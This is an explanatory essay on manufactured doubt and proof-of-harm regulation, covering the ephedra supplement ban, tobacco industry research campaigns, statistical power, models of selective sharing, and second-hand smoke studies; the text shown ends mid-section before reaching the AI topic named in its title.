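# Manufactured doubt and proof-of-harm rules, from tobacco to AI

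## Why a rule that waits for proof of harm rewards doubt

Under a proof-of-harm rule, a company may sell a product or continue a practice until someone shows that it causes harm. The United States regulates food and dietary supplements this way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Dietary Supplements*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally takes no action on them until something goes wrong with a product already on the market. Such a rule gives the seller of a suspect product a reason to keep the evidence in dispute, because sales continue as long as the question looks open. Historians, journalists and public-health researchers have documented campaigns by tobacco, chemical and fossil-fuel companies to do this, often from internal papers that came out in lawsuits. Whether AI companies use the same methods is a newer and more contested question.

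### One compound under two rules

A proof-of-harm rule has two parts that people often confuse. The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence, either the regulator or victim, or the maker. The standard of proof determines how strong that evidence must be. A common standard in American civil law is the "preponderance of the evidence", which means the claim is more likely true than not. A legislature can change either part without changing the other.

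American law has put the same compound, ephedrine, under two opposite burdens of proof. Ephedrine is a stimulant that raises blood pressure and heart rate. Porter (2007) explained to Congress in *Dietary Supplements* that manufacturers sold it both as an asthma and decongestant drug and as a herb, ephedra, in pills for weight loss and bodybuilding. Researchers who compared three herbal products with ephedrine capsules found similar effects, although supplement advocates called the herb gentler.

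Drugs need pre-market approval, which means the maker must show that a drug is safe before selling it. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* bars anyone from selling a new drug without an approved application, which must contain full reports of the investigations into the drug's safety and effectiveness. The FDA must refuse the application if the tests show that the drug is unsafe. It must also refuse if they "do not show that such drug is safe" or if the agency has too little information to decide, so inconclusive evidence keeps a drug off the market.

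The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 reversed this for supplements. A supplement is illegal if it presents "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when used as the label suggests, but under the U.S. Code the government must prove each element of that claim, and courts decide the matter without deferring to the agency. New ingredients are an exception, because the government can act against them when adequate safety information is lacking. An established supplement therefore stays on sale if the evidence of harm is inconclusive.

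Sources disagree about how much the government had to prove. Porter says the FDA must demonstrate that a supplement causes harm. In its *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004), which banned ephedra, the FDA read the law as requiring evidence of risk, but not proof that the product had injured any particular person. It considered a risk unreasonable if the risk outweighed the product's benefits. A Utah company, Nutraceutical, challenged the ban. According to the Tenth Circuit (2006), the federal appeals court in Denver, the trial judge held that the FDA had failed to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that doses of 10 milligrams a day or less posed an unreasonable risk, and barred the agency from enforcing the ban against Nutraceutical's products in that range. The appeals court reversed that decision in August 2006.

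The FDA first proposed limits on ephedra in June 1997. It withdrew the main ones in 2000, and the ban took effect in April 2004. For almost seven years, people could buy a product that the agency had publicly linked to deaths.

### Which doubt counts as manufactured

Manufactured doubt is the deliberate misrepresentation of knowable evidence to make a question look more open than it is. This definition closely follows the one in *The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021), which was derived from the documented conduct of the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, a pesticide maker and a circle of scientists who disputed climate research. It excludes honest uncertainty, where the evidence does not settle the question, and unintentional error, even when the error is convenient. It also excludes ordinary lobbying. A company that tells legislators a rule will eliminate jobs or restrict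 choice is arguing about how to respond to the evidence, without necessarily misrepresenting it.

The ephedra dispute contained most of these. GAO's *Dietary Supplements* (1999), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, criticised the FDA's proposed dose limit for resting on only 13 reports of adverse events. GAO had nothing to sell and accepted that ephedra might be dangerous, so its doubt was honest. Its criticism led the FDA to withdraw the limit. The supplement makers' trade association, the Council for Responsible Nutrition, paid for a report with a similar message. The Tan Sheet's *FDA Ephedrine Adverse Event Data Questioned By GAO* (1999) summarised that report as finding that adverse event reports do not establish causation. The conclusion is defensible despite the sponsor's interest in it. The FDA itself later wrote that isolated reports might not be enough without pharmacological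 and clinical evidence.

A letter from Metabolife, which made a leading ephedra pill, is harder to classify. According to Government Executive's *Buildup to a Ban* (2004), the head of the firm told the FDA in April 1998 that it had "never received one notice from a consumer" of a serious adverse event. GAO later reviewed the firm's records of health-related calls from May 1997 to July 2002 and, as Porter reports, counted 96 accounts of heart attack, stroke, seizure, cardiac arrest or death. The company counted 78. GAO testified in July 2003 that, where the records gave the dose or length of use, most of the serious events involved people who had followed the label. If the firm knew of such calls when it wrote, the letter was a clear case of manufactured doubt. But most of the five years GAO reviewed came after the letter, so the count alone does not prove that the statement was false when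 it was made.

Manufactured doubt is usually hard to identify because its definition depends on intent, which Goldberg and Vandenberg concede outsiders cannot always establish. They add that legal discovery, which forces companies to hand over internal documents, was essential to their five cases. Some of the 28 tactics they list also have honest uses. Identifying manufactured doubt is even harder when each statement in a campaign is true. A company can misrepresent the evidence as a whole by publicising only the genuine results that favour it, and the statistics of rare diseases provide plenty of those.

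### How a real harm disappears in small studies

Suppose a disease strikes 1% of people who do not use a product and 1.3% of those who do. The relative risk, the rate among users divided by the rate among non-users, is 1.3. Among a million users, even this small increase means 3,000 extra cases.

Researchers now follow 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users. On average they will see 13 cases in the first group and 10 in the second, a gap of three. Chance moves that gap about a great deal. Its standard deviation is

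√(1,000 × 0.013 × 0.987 + 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 4.8 cases.

Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than one time in twenty when the product has no effect. Here the gap would have to reach about 1.96 × 4.8, or between nine and ten cases, which is three times its true average size. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect, and here it is roughly 10%. About nine in ten such studies will therefore report "no effect" when there is one, even if nobody has done anything wrong.

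Power improves with size, but slowly:

| People in each group | Average cases, unexposed | Average cases, exposed | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 13 | about 10% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 65 | about 29% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 130 | about 51% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 260 | about 80% |

Researchers commonly aim for 80% power. The number of people they need in each group is approximately

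n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two disease rates. With 0.01 and 0.013 the answer is a little under 20,000. Because the difference between the rates is squared, a harm half as large would need nearly four times as many people.

This arithmetic helps anyone who wants to keep a question open. If ten teams each run the small study, the most likely outcome is one significant result and nine that are not significant. A company can then say, truthfully, that nine out of ten studies found no significant link. Pooling the ten would give 10,000 people in each group and an even chance of detecting the harm, so counting studies hides evidence that pooling could reveal. The one significant result also overstates the harm, because a study this small must show a gap of about ten cases to reach significance, when the true average is three. That larger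 gap suggests a relative risk near 2. When the next team finds a smaller effect, critics can say the first result failed to replicate.

### From "not proven" to "safe"

In a small study with the average outcome, 13 cases against 10, the difference is 0.3 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from −0.6 to +1.2 points. The product could protect people or more than double their risk, so "no effect" is not a fair summary of the result.

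Even trained researchers write such summaries. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examines the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten psychology journals, all of which mentioned a nonsignificant result. It estimates that 76% to 85% of such articles treated the result as the absence of an effect, and that only 4% to 8% raised the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. The coding was strict, since a phrase such as "the groups were similar" counted as a mistake, and the findings may not apply to toxicology. Even so, a legislator or journalist is unlikely to be more careful than the scientists. *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 17*, a guide for health policymakers, lists confusing inconclusive evidence with "evidence of no effect" among the common mistakes.

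Showing that a product is safe takes a different kind of test. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, points out that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, but not for it. To support a claim of safety, researchers must first specify how large a harm would matter, then show that the data rule out a harm that large. In the example above, a team that wanted to rule out an increase of 0.3 points would need about 17,000 people in each group even if the product were harmless, nearly as many as it would need to prove harm.

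Someone has to decide whether a product can be sold while the evidence is inconclusive, and a proof-of-harm rule allows the sale. This default is a legal choice, not a mistake in reasoning. If the law required pre-market approval, the same study of 2,000 people would keep the product off the shelves. Customers who see the product on sale under a proof-of-harm rule may assume that someone has checked it.

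### When delay pays

The incentive fits in one line. Producing doubt pays while

expected delay × yearly profit at stake > cost of producing the doubt.

The profit at stake is the profit the expected rule would remove. The expected delay is the probability that the campaign works multiplied by how long it would then delay the rule.

Suppose a product earns $100 million a year, and a ban would end that income. A campaign of commissioned studies, expert witnesses and publicity costs $20 million and has a one in four chance of delaying the ban by four years. The expected delay is one year, worth $100 million, so the company gains $80 million on average, even though the campaign will probably fail. The campaign would break even at an expected delay of about ten weeks. It doesn't have to persuade anyone that the product is safe. According to a commentary in Project Syndicate, manufacturers' hired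 experts often call the evidence inconclusive rather than deny a link between exposure and disease.

Economists have built fuller versions. *Manufacturing Doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2018) models an industry that can buy costly reports that its activity is harmless, and a benevolent government that follows what citizens believe about the danger. The citizens do not know that the industry is misleading them. The paper finds that the industry does best to stop buying reports at some point. The simple inequality suggests the same, since spending on doubt makes no sense once it no longer delays regulation.

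The inequality leaves out injury to users unless the company expects to pay for it later. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that courts will make the company pay $90 million in compensation for each extra year of sales. A year of delay is then worth $10 million, which is less than the $20 million the campaign costs, so the company loses money by manufacturing doubt. Liability can therefore partly substitute for regulation, but only if victims can prove their cases. That requirement gives the company a second reason to dispute causation.

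Pre-market approval reverses the incentive. A year of unresolved doubt costs the maker $100 million, so the maker wants the question settled. But the same money also gives it a reason to hide unfavorable trial results or exaggerate favorable ones. The inequality also holds for sincere companies as well as deceitful ones. A firm that truly believes its product is harmless would find it just as profitable to pay for more research, and sometimes it would be right about the product.

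### The case for demanding proof

Regulators sometimes miss real harms and sometimes act on false alarms, and a weak standard of proof increases the false alarms. If a product that causes no disease is tested against twenty unrelated diseases at the usual threshold, the chance that at least one test will wrongly show a significant harm is about 40%. An agency that acted on the first alarming result would therefore ban about 40% of the harmless products it tested this way. People who wanted those products would lose them, and the money spent on replacing them would protect nobody. Porter notes that at a public meeting on ephedra in 2000, some users described severe side effects after minimal doses, while others described life-changing weight loss. A later review found that ephedra produced modest short-term weight loss.

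Requiring proof of harm also limits a regulator's power. After the appeals court upheld the ephedra ban, Nutraceutical's lawyer, Jonathan Emord, complained in SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Court Backs FDAs Ephedra Ban, Risk-Benefit Ruling* that the FDA could now effectively tell any company that it disliked the company and wanted it gone. He was speaking for a client, but the worry is reasonable, because an agency that need not show its evidence can punish a firm for being unpopular or favour a rival that can afford better lawyers. Supplement makers also argue that they enjoy no special privilege. According to SupplySide Supplement Journal's *FD&C*, their trade association maintains in a white paper that the government bears the same burden for ordinary food.

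The ephedra record supports this side. A dose limit based on 13 reports was poor regulation, and the criticism forced the FDA to do better. By 2004 the agency could draw on the drug's known pharmacology and peer-reviewed studies as well as injury reports.

But much of the evidence of harm comes from people already exposed, because researchers cannot give people a suspected poison to see what happens. The longer regulators wait for proof, the more people are exposed. Waiting does not always produce good evidence either. Porter notes that herbal supplements were not tested before sale, so the FDA had no baseline of known side effects. It depended on voluntary reports from customers, who often took several products at once and were less inclined than others to complain. A burden of proof works badly when it falls on the party with the least access to the evidence, and here it fell on the FDA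 while Metabolife had about five years of customers' health-related calls in its own files.

How much proof to demand depends partly on what each mistake would cost. Let H be the harm done by leaving a dangerous product on sale, B the loss from banning a harmless one, and p the probability that the product is dangerous. Banning it does less damage on average when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × B, that is, when

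p > B ÷ (B + H).

If leaving a harmful product on sale and banning a safe one are equally bad, the threshold for a ban is a 50% probability of harm, which is the preponderance standard. If leaving the harmful product on sale would be nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%; if banning the safe one would be nine times as bad, it rises to 90%. A high standard is therefore right for a valuable product with a minor suspected defect, but hard to defend for a trivial product that may kill. No ratio between the two harms justifies requiring certainty, the standard that most helps anyone manufacturing doubt.

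Anyone who accuses an industry of manufacturing doubt therefore needs to show what proof the rule demanded and from whom. They also need to show what the industry did to the evidence, apart from arguing over it, and how much delay followed beyond what honest uncertainty would have caused anyway.

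## Cigarettes: paying for research to keep a question open

Cigarette makers in the 1950s operated under about as pure a proof-of-harm rule as American law has had. They could sell cigarettes without anyone's approval, and a smoker who fell ill had to prove in court that smoking was the cause. Their conduct is unusually well documented because lawsuits and whistleblowers later made their internal papers public. The first research based on those papers appeared in 1995, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*.

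### From the Plaza Hotel to the "Frank Statement"

The surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed the link in 1950. The 1950 study compared the smoking histories of lung cancer patients with those of other patients. Such comparisons depend on people's memories and can't rule out that some other trait leads people both to smoke and to fall ill.

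In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, which had the largest circulation of any publication in the world, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The following year doctors at the Sloan-Kettering cancer centre in New York reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours, and national newspapers covered the finding. The tobacco industry panicked, according to the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, whose account Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) follow in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*.

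In December 1953 the heads of the major tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and turned to the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. Its head, John W. Hill, convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. Paying for more research lets a company look responsible while it keeps the argument going, which is easier than attacking scientists and having to win.

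On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers. It said there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer and that the authorities disagreed about the cause. The companies promised to put people's health above every other business consideration and to pay for research into tobacco and health. They did not specify what would count as proof, so they would not have to withdraw the claim, whatever later studies found.

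### What the Committee paid for

The promised research body was the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. Its scientific head was C. C. Little, a prominent geneticist. In 1954 the Committee sent a pamphlet, "A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy", to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. It stressed research favourable to the industry and questioned the rest. Weatherall and colleagues cite it as an example of selective sharing, or publicising only the genuine results that favour one side.

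The Committee also gave grants, mostly to university scientists, and much of the work was sound. A large part of it dealt with the basic biology of cancer and heart disease, such as heredity, viruses and immunity. The Committee supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, whose research showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His results were useful to cigarette makers because every additional cause of lung cancer made it easier to dispute the role of smoking in a particular case.

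The Committee paid for much less research on how cigarettes affect smokers. In the early 1970s, Freddy Homburger used Council funding to expose hamsters to cigarette smoke. He later said that the Council's staff pressed him not to describe the resulting growths as cancer. He lost his funding. The companies spent more than $200 million on the Council's research over about four decades, a small sum for an industry with billions of dollars in yearly sales.

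The grants were also useful to the industry in court and in Congress. A Philip Morris memo of 1978 described the Council as an industry "shield". According to the memo, the Council had given company lawyers technical help for trials and supplied spokesmen for congressional hearings, and the money spent on it provided a base for introducing witnesses. None of this required a grant to produce a misleading result. A witness could point to millions of dollars' worth of research in progress to suggest to a jury or a congressional committee that the question was still open.

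In January 1964 the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public health officer, reported that smoking was a cause of lung cancer in men. Congress responded in 1965 by requiring cigarette packets to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous" to health. Cigarette advertisements stayed on American television until 1971.

By 1969 the companies could no longer rely on public ignorance. A memo that year from Brown and Williamson, a large manufacturer, proposed a publicity campaign and explained its purpose with the words "Doubt is our product". The author reasoned that doubt was the best way to compete with the facts already in the public's mind and to establish a controversy. He admitted that the firm had no information showing that cigarettes were good for anyone's health.

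The memo is strong evidence of intent, but it came from one company, and its author also wrote that people in the business regarded the controversy as real. The memo alone therefore does not prove that he was urging others to deny something he believed, though other documents come closer to proving it.

### Private knowledge and public statements

In 1953, before the Plaza meeting, Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the medical literature for the company and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In 1958, three British tobacco scientists toured American companies and laboratories and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking causes lung cancer. In 1963, Brown and Williamson's chief lawyer, Addison Yeaman, wrote that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, an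 addictive drug. In 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies testified to a congressional subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

The federal government sued the main manufacturers in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law written with organised crime in mind. It was a civil case, so nobody risked prison. Judge Gladys Kessler heard it without a jury for nine months and ruled in 2006. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2016), her ruling contained over 4,000 findings of fact and held that the government had proved an illegal racketeering enterprise by "overwhelming evidence". One finding, quoted in the blog post *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009), was that over roughly fifty years the companies had defended their public positions on smoking and disease to protect themselves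 from health claims.

Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) argued that the pledges in the Frank Statement were not false when made, and that the industry had fulfilled them through decades of Council research. It also argued that the government had failed to show that the statements mattered to anyone's decision to buy cigarettes. The point about the pledges has some merit, because the companies did pay for research and the evidence was less complete in January 1954 than in 1964. Even in the late 1950s, Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, was arguing that a shared genetic cause might explain the link. But the argument does not explain why the companies kept calling the question open for decades after their own staff had stopped doing so.

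In 2009 a three-judge appeal panel unanimously upheld the ruling's finding of liability and almost all its remedies, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group whose affiliated fund had joined the case. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010, according to the U.S. Surgeon General's *Appendix 14.2*. A 1998 legal settlement had already dissolved the Council and two other industry bodies, and the 2006 ruling barred the companies from re-creating them in form or function, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. The companies also had to keep their internal litigation documents public for another 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA*.

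These remedies did little to make delay less profitable. An appeals court had ruled in 2005 that the government could not use the racketeering law to recover past profits. The judge could still order the companies to publish corrections, but they contested those too. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc., et al*, they fought for 16 years against the signs meant for stores. The signs went up in nearly 200,000 stores in October 2023 and stayed until June 2025.

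The campaign's deceit is easier to establish than how long it delayed reform. Reform might have been slow even without any misleading pamphlets, because smoking was part of ordinary life, including among doctors and legislators, and the industry gave generously to politicians. Weatherall and colleagues built their model partly to answer this objection, since in a simulation they could remove the propagandist and leave everything else unchanged.

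### How true results can mislead

The model contains scientists, policymakers and one propagandist. The scientists choose between an established treatment, which works 50% of the time, and a new one. The new one is slightly better, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each starts with a random degree of confidence that the new treatment is better. In every round, those who think it is probably better test it a fixed number of times and share the results with their neighbours in a network. All the scientists then update their confidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

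Policymakers do not run tests. They begin sceptical, with an average confidence of 25% that the new treatment is better, and each listens to some of the scientists. The propagandist wants the policymakers to prefer the worse treatment. He sees every study but shows them only those in which the new treatment happened to do badly. He fabricates nothing and has no influence on the scientists.

In tobacco terms, the better treatment corresponds to the conclusion that smoking kills. The propagandist's raw material is the ordinary scatter of honest results, and the amount of it depends heavily on the size of each study. Suppose the new treatment really works 60% of the time. A ten-trial study will show four or fewer successes about 17% of the time, which makes the treatment look worse than the old one. A hundred-trial study will show fewer than 50 successes only about 2% of the time. If scientists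 have the budget for 1,000 trials in all, the way they divide it determines how many contrary results exist:

| Trials in each study | Number of studies | Chance that a study looks contrary | Contrary studies expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| 10 | 100 | about 17% | about 17 |
| 50 | 20 | about 6% | about 1 |
| 100 | 10 | about 2% | about 0.2 |

The total amount of evidence is the same in every row, yet a hundred small studies give the propagandist roughly a hundred times as many contrary results as ten larger ones. This is the problem of low statistical power again, except that the propagandist is now collecting the studies that missed the effect.

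Bayes' rule makes it possible to calculate what the collection does to a policymaker. If the only possibilities are a 60% and a 40% success rate, each success multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. A set of results with s successes and f failures therefore multiplies the odds by

1.5^(s − f).

If 20 scientists each run one ten-trial study of the new treatment per round, an average study will have six successes and four failures. About three of the 20 studies will look contrary, and together they will contain, on average, 9.4 more failures than successes.

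In an average round, a policymaker who listens to two scientists hears four more successes than failures from them and 9.4 more failures than successes from the propagandist. Her confidence in the better treatment falls from 25% to about 4%. If she listens to ten scientists, she hears 20 more successes than failures from them, while the propagandist's results stay the same, and her confidence rises from 25% to about 96%. Her confidence rises in an average round only if she listens to at least five scientists.

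Adding scientists does not necessarily help a policymaker reach the truth. If she has time for only six in a field of 20, they supply a surplus of 12 successes, which outweighs the propagandist's surplus of 9.4 failures, and she will drift towards the truth. If the field doubles to 40 and she still has time for only six, the propagandist's surplus doubles to 18.8 and she drifts away from the truth. Larger studies do help, because if every scientist runs a hundred trials, each supplies a surplus of 20 successes, while the contrary results from all 20 scientists give the propagandist a surplus of fewer than two failures per round.

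The full simulations show the same pattern. Weatherall and colleagues varied the number of scientists from 4 to 50, the trials per study from 1 to 1,000 and the new treatment's success rate from 51% to 70%. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs. Under many of these settings, the scientists settled on the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the falsehood. Without the propagandist, policymakers lagged only slightly behind the scientists.

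The paper summarises the contest in one line. If B(t) is a policymaker's confidence in the better treatment at round t, then on average

B(t + 1) = Y_P × Y_S × B(t),

where Y_S, the effect of the scientists, is always above 1 and Y_P, the effect of the propagandist, is always below 1. When the product of the two is below 1, every further round of debate moves the policymaker away from the truth. A long scientific controversy then benefits the propagandist even if the scientists eventually reach the right answer. When the product is above 1 he can only slow the policymaker down. Under a proof-of-harm rule, that may be all a company needs.

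### Is it worth running studies at all?

The tobacco companies did more than pass on other people's results, so the paper tests a second strategy, called biased production, in which the propagandist runs honest experiments of his own but publishes only those that favour the worse treatment. This works best when each experiment is as small as possible. With money for 1,000 trials, he could run 1,000 one-trial studies and publish only the failures, about 400 if the true success rate is 60%. Policymakers would then see a treatment that had apparently never worked. If he spent all the money on one large experiment, it would almost certainly favour the better treatment, and he would have nothing to publish.

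Biased production works in the model, but selective sharing often works better, especially when the scientific community is large and the question is difficult. Selective sharing also costs less, because other people pay for the studies, and it is safer, because critics can discount a company's own research once they know who paid for it. The cheapest form of manufactured doubt therefore involves no falsified data or sponsored papers, and its citations are all accurate.

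Journalists can produce a similar effect without meaning to. From 1949 to 1987 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, required stations to give balanced coverage of controversial public issues. Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used this rule to demand coverage of research that favoured it. In another version of the model, a journalist replaces the propagandist and reports one result for each side in every round, repeating an old one if a side has nothing new. Policymakers who relied on her still moved towards the truth, because results favouring the better treatment are stronger on average. But they moved more slowly than if she had reported every result, and often more slowly than if she had picked two at random.

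Real policymakers can be less trusting than those in the model, who take every study at face value and never ask why one source sends them only bad news. The model's policymakers may also count a study twice if both its author and the propagandist send it to them. When the modellers removed this double counting, the propagandist became less effective, but the pattern remained. A policymaker could defend herself further if she knew how many studies existed. With a 60% success rate, the new treatment should produce about 17 contrary results in 100 studies, but those 17 would look like a serious problem to someone who didn't know the total.

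### Choosing whom to fund

A company can also influence the scientists themselves without bribing any of them. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, call this industrial selection. In their historical case, many cardiologists in the 1970s believed that drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks, but they disagreed about how to test them. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which takes years, while Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle measured whether the drug made the heartbeat more regular, which takes days or weeks.

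Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quick measure. They published a lot, and some went on to write textbooks and sit on FDA advisory panels, until the quick measure became the field's default. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989, a large randomised trial found that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death. Estimates of the deaths they caused range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands. Morganroth held the same views before and after he took industry money, so he could truthfully say it had not changed his mind.

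Holman and Bruner then simulated a field of 20 scientists who update their beliefs rationally and ignore who funds them. Each has a method that makes a drug look somewhat better or worse than it is. A company gives extra money to those whose methods make its drug look better, so they can run more trials. They then have more influence on their colleagues and train more of the newcomers, who inherit their methods. Even modest funding made the field noticeably less likely to reach the right conclusion. The effect disappears if everybody starts with the same method, because the company then has no method to favor over another.

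Public money can make this worse. In a version of the simulation with a government agency that funded the most productive scientists, the agency tended to reward those the company had already made productive. The field did better when the agency ignored company-funded work in awarding grants, though that policy would be hard to defend to a scientist who had done such work honestly.

The tobacco Committee's support for Hueper fits this pattern, as does its choice of Little, who had long emphasised the role of heredity in cancer before the industry hired him. But both models leave out an important feature of the Committee's grants, because every scientist in them studies the same question and Hueper was studying a different one. Research into asbestos does not contradict research into smoking, but it lets a company's lawyers point to another cause and takes up the time of scientists who might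 have worked on cigarettes.

The sugar industry provides a better-documented example of steering research to other questions. Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015), in *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, studied 319 industry documents from one scientific adviser's papers. By 1950, three years before the Plaza meeting, the industry's research foundation had evidence implicating sugar in tooth decay. In that year's annual report, it stated that its dental research aimed to control decay by means other than eating less carbohydrate. In the late 1960s it helped to pay for work on an enzyme to break up plaque and on a vaccine against decay. A federal programme launched in 1971 adopted 78% of the research priorities that the industry had submitted and left out work that could have harmed sugar sales. The industry's share of responsibility is uncertain because the documents come from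 a single collection and the researchers could not interview the people involved. Robert Hockett, who had directed the sugar foundation's science, joined the tobacco Committee in 1954.

This modelling cannot establish what happened with cigarettes, as Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge. They claim only that their model describes a process that could occur, and that the historical record makes it more credible. The model leaves out the influence of voters, donors and policymakers' own smoking. The results also exclude runs in which the scientists reached the wrong answer, which made up at most a tenth of the total.

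The model is also hard to apply to lung cancer because selective sharing works best when the true effect is small, and the effect of smoking on lung cancer is very large. The 1964 report put the average male smoker's risk at nine to ten times that of a non-smoker. If a study followed 1,000 smokers and 1,000 non-smokers for long enough to expect ten cases among the smokers and one among the non-smokers, it would find no more cases among the smokers than among the non-smokers only about once in 500 times. With 13 expected cases against ten, a relative risk of 1.3, a study of the same size would do so about three times in ten. The cigarette companies therefore had few contrary studies of smokers to share, which helps to explain why they relied so heavily on other causes of cancer and on a standard of proof that they never defined. They had better prospects with second-hand smoke, where the relative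 risk is much closer to 1.

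## Second-hand smoke: changing what counts as proof

Evidence that second-hand smoke harms non-smokers began to appear in the 1970s, as Bero recounts in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, and in 1981 Takeshi Hirayama published an influential study linking the smoke to lung cancer. By 1986 both the Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences had concluded that it causes disease. Smoking bans in offices and restaurants would reduce sales, so the cigarette companies again had a reason to keep the evidence in dispute. This time the effect was small enough that honest studies often missed it. The companies again attacked the findings, but Philip Morris also tried to change how strong a finding had to be before governments could act on it.

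### A small risk spread over millions

The British epidemiologists Peto and Doll (1986), in *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply*, thought that second-hand smoke raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by about 20% to 50%, a relative risk of 1.2 to 1.5. The relative risk for male smokers was nine or ten.

Suppose 10 in every 100,000 unexposed non-smokers get lung cancer each year, compared with 13 in every 100,000 exposed ones, a relative risk of 1.3. The smoke adds only 3 in 100,000 to one person's yearly risk, but if 50 million people are exposed, that is 1,500 more cases a year. Researchers would have to follow about 200,000 people in each group for ten years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

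Most researchers instead started with people who had lung cancer and compared their exposure with that of people without it. These studies were often small too, because few people who have never smoked get the disease. A study of 45 patients and 90 healthy people, half of them exposed, would have to find a relative risk of about 2 to reach statistical significance. If the true relative risk is 1.3, the chance of a significant result is about 11%.

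In June 1986 *The Times* of London reported one such study under a headline saying passive smoking posed "no significant danger". The newspaper gave the study's size as over 12,000 people, but the relevant data came from 47 patients, as Peto and Doll (1986) pointed out in *Passive smoking*. The estimated relative risk was 1.1, with confidence limits of 0.5 and 2.4, so the study could neither show an effect nor exclude a substantial one. The industry-funded Tobacco Advisory Council took up the story within three days. In Quillette's *Dogmatism, Data, and Public Health* (2023), an epidemiologist who later doubted the official reports describes a more careful response. He and his colleagues saw no clear association in their own data, but they had few cases and expected a small effect, so they drew no conclusion.

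A small association can also come from some other difference between the groups, which epidemiologists call a confounder, and a larger study does not remove it. Suppose a poor diet doubles the risk of lung cancer, and half of smokers' wives eat badly but only a fifth of non-smokers' wives do. The smokers' wives will then have 25% more lung cancer (1.5 ÷ 1.2) even if the smoke is harmless. A confounder could account for all of the ninefold or tenfold risk among smokers only if it raised the risk at least that much itself.

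False answers can have the same effect. Some women who say they have never smoked are wrong or lying, and smokers tend to marry smokers. If these women run ten times the normal risk, and make up 3% of the supposed non-smokers married to smokers but 1% of those married to non-smokers, marriage to a smoker will falsely appear to raise risk by about 17%.

This was a reasonable objection to Hirayama's study, but the tobacco companies tried to prove it by unfair means. According to Bero, their law firm, Covington and Burling, managed a study in Japan that was nominally run by Japanese researchers. The paper appeared in 1995 with Peter Lee, an industry consultant, as its only author. It acknowledged tobacco money but not the lawyers' role. Eiji Yano, one of the Japanese researchers, had kept the original data. He later reported that Lee's analysis left out results that did not support the objection,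 and that analysing the full data changed the conclusion.

Mistakes can also hide a real effect. A woman whose husband does not smoke may breathe smoke at work all day, yet a study of married couples will count her as unexposed. Peto and Doll complained that Lee and his co-authors had discussed only the biases that might exaggerate the risk.

### "Sand in the gears"

By 1990 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was preparing a formal assessment of second-hand smoke. Landman and Glantz (2009), in *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Undermine Policy-Relevant Research*, report that Philip Morris designed a "sand in the gears" strategy of political and administrative tactics against the assessment. Thomas Bliley, a Republican congressman from Virginia, helped carry out these tactics, which delayed the assessment by about two and a half years, until December 1992.

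One tactic was to change the rules while the EPA was working on its report. The companies lobbied the administration of the first President Bush for an executive order imposing new risk-assessment standards on federal agencies, which would have delayed the report, according to Muggli, Hurt and Repace (2004), in *The tobacco industry's political efforts to derail the EPA report on ETS*. (ETS stands for environmental tobacco smoke, another name for second-hand smoke.) *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* documents that in April 1991 the leaders of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, approved a plan to prevent the assessment's release, which suggests that they did not simply want it corrected.

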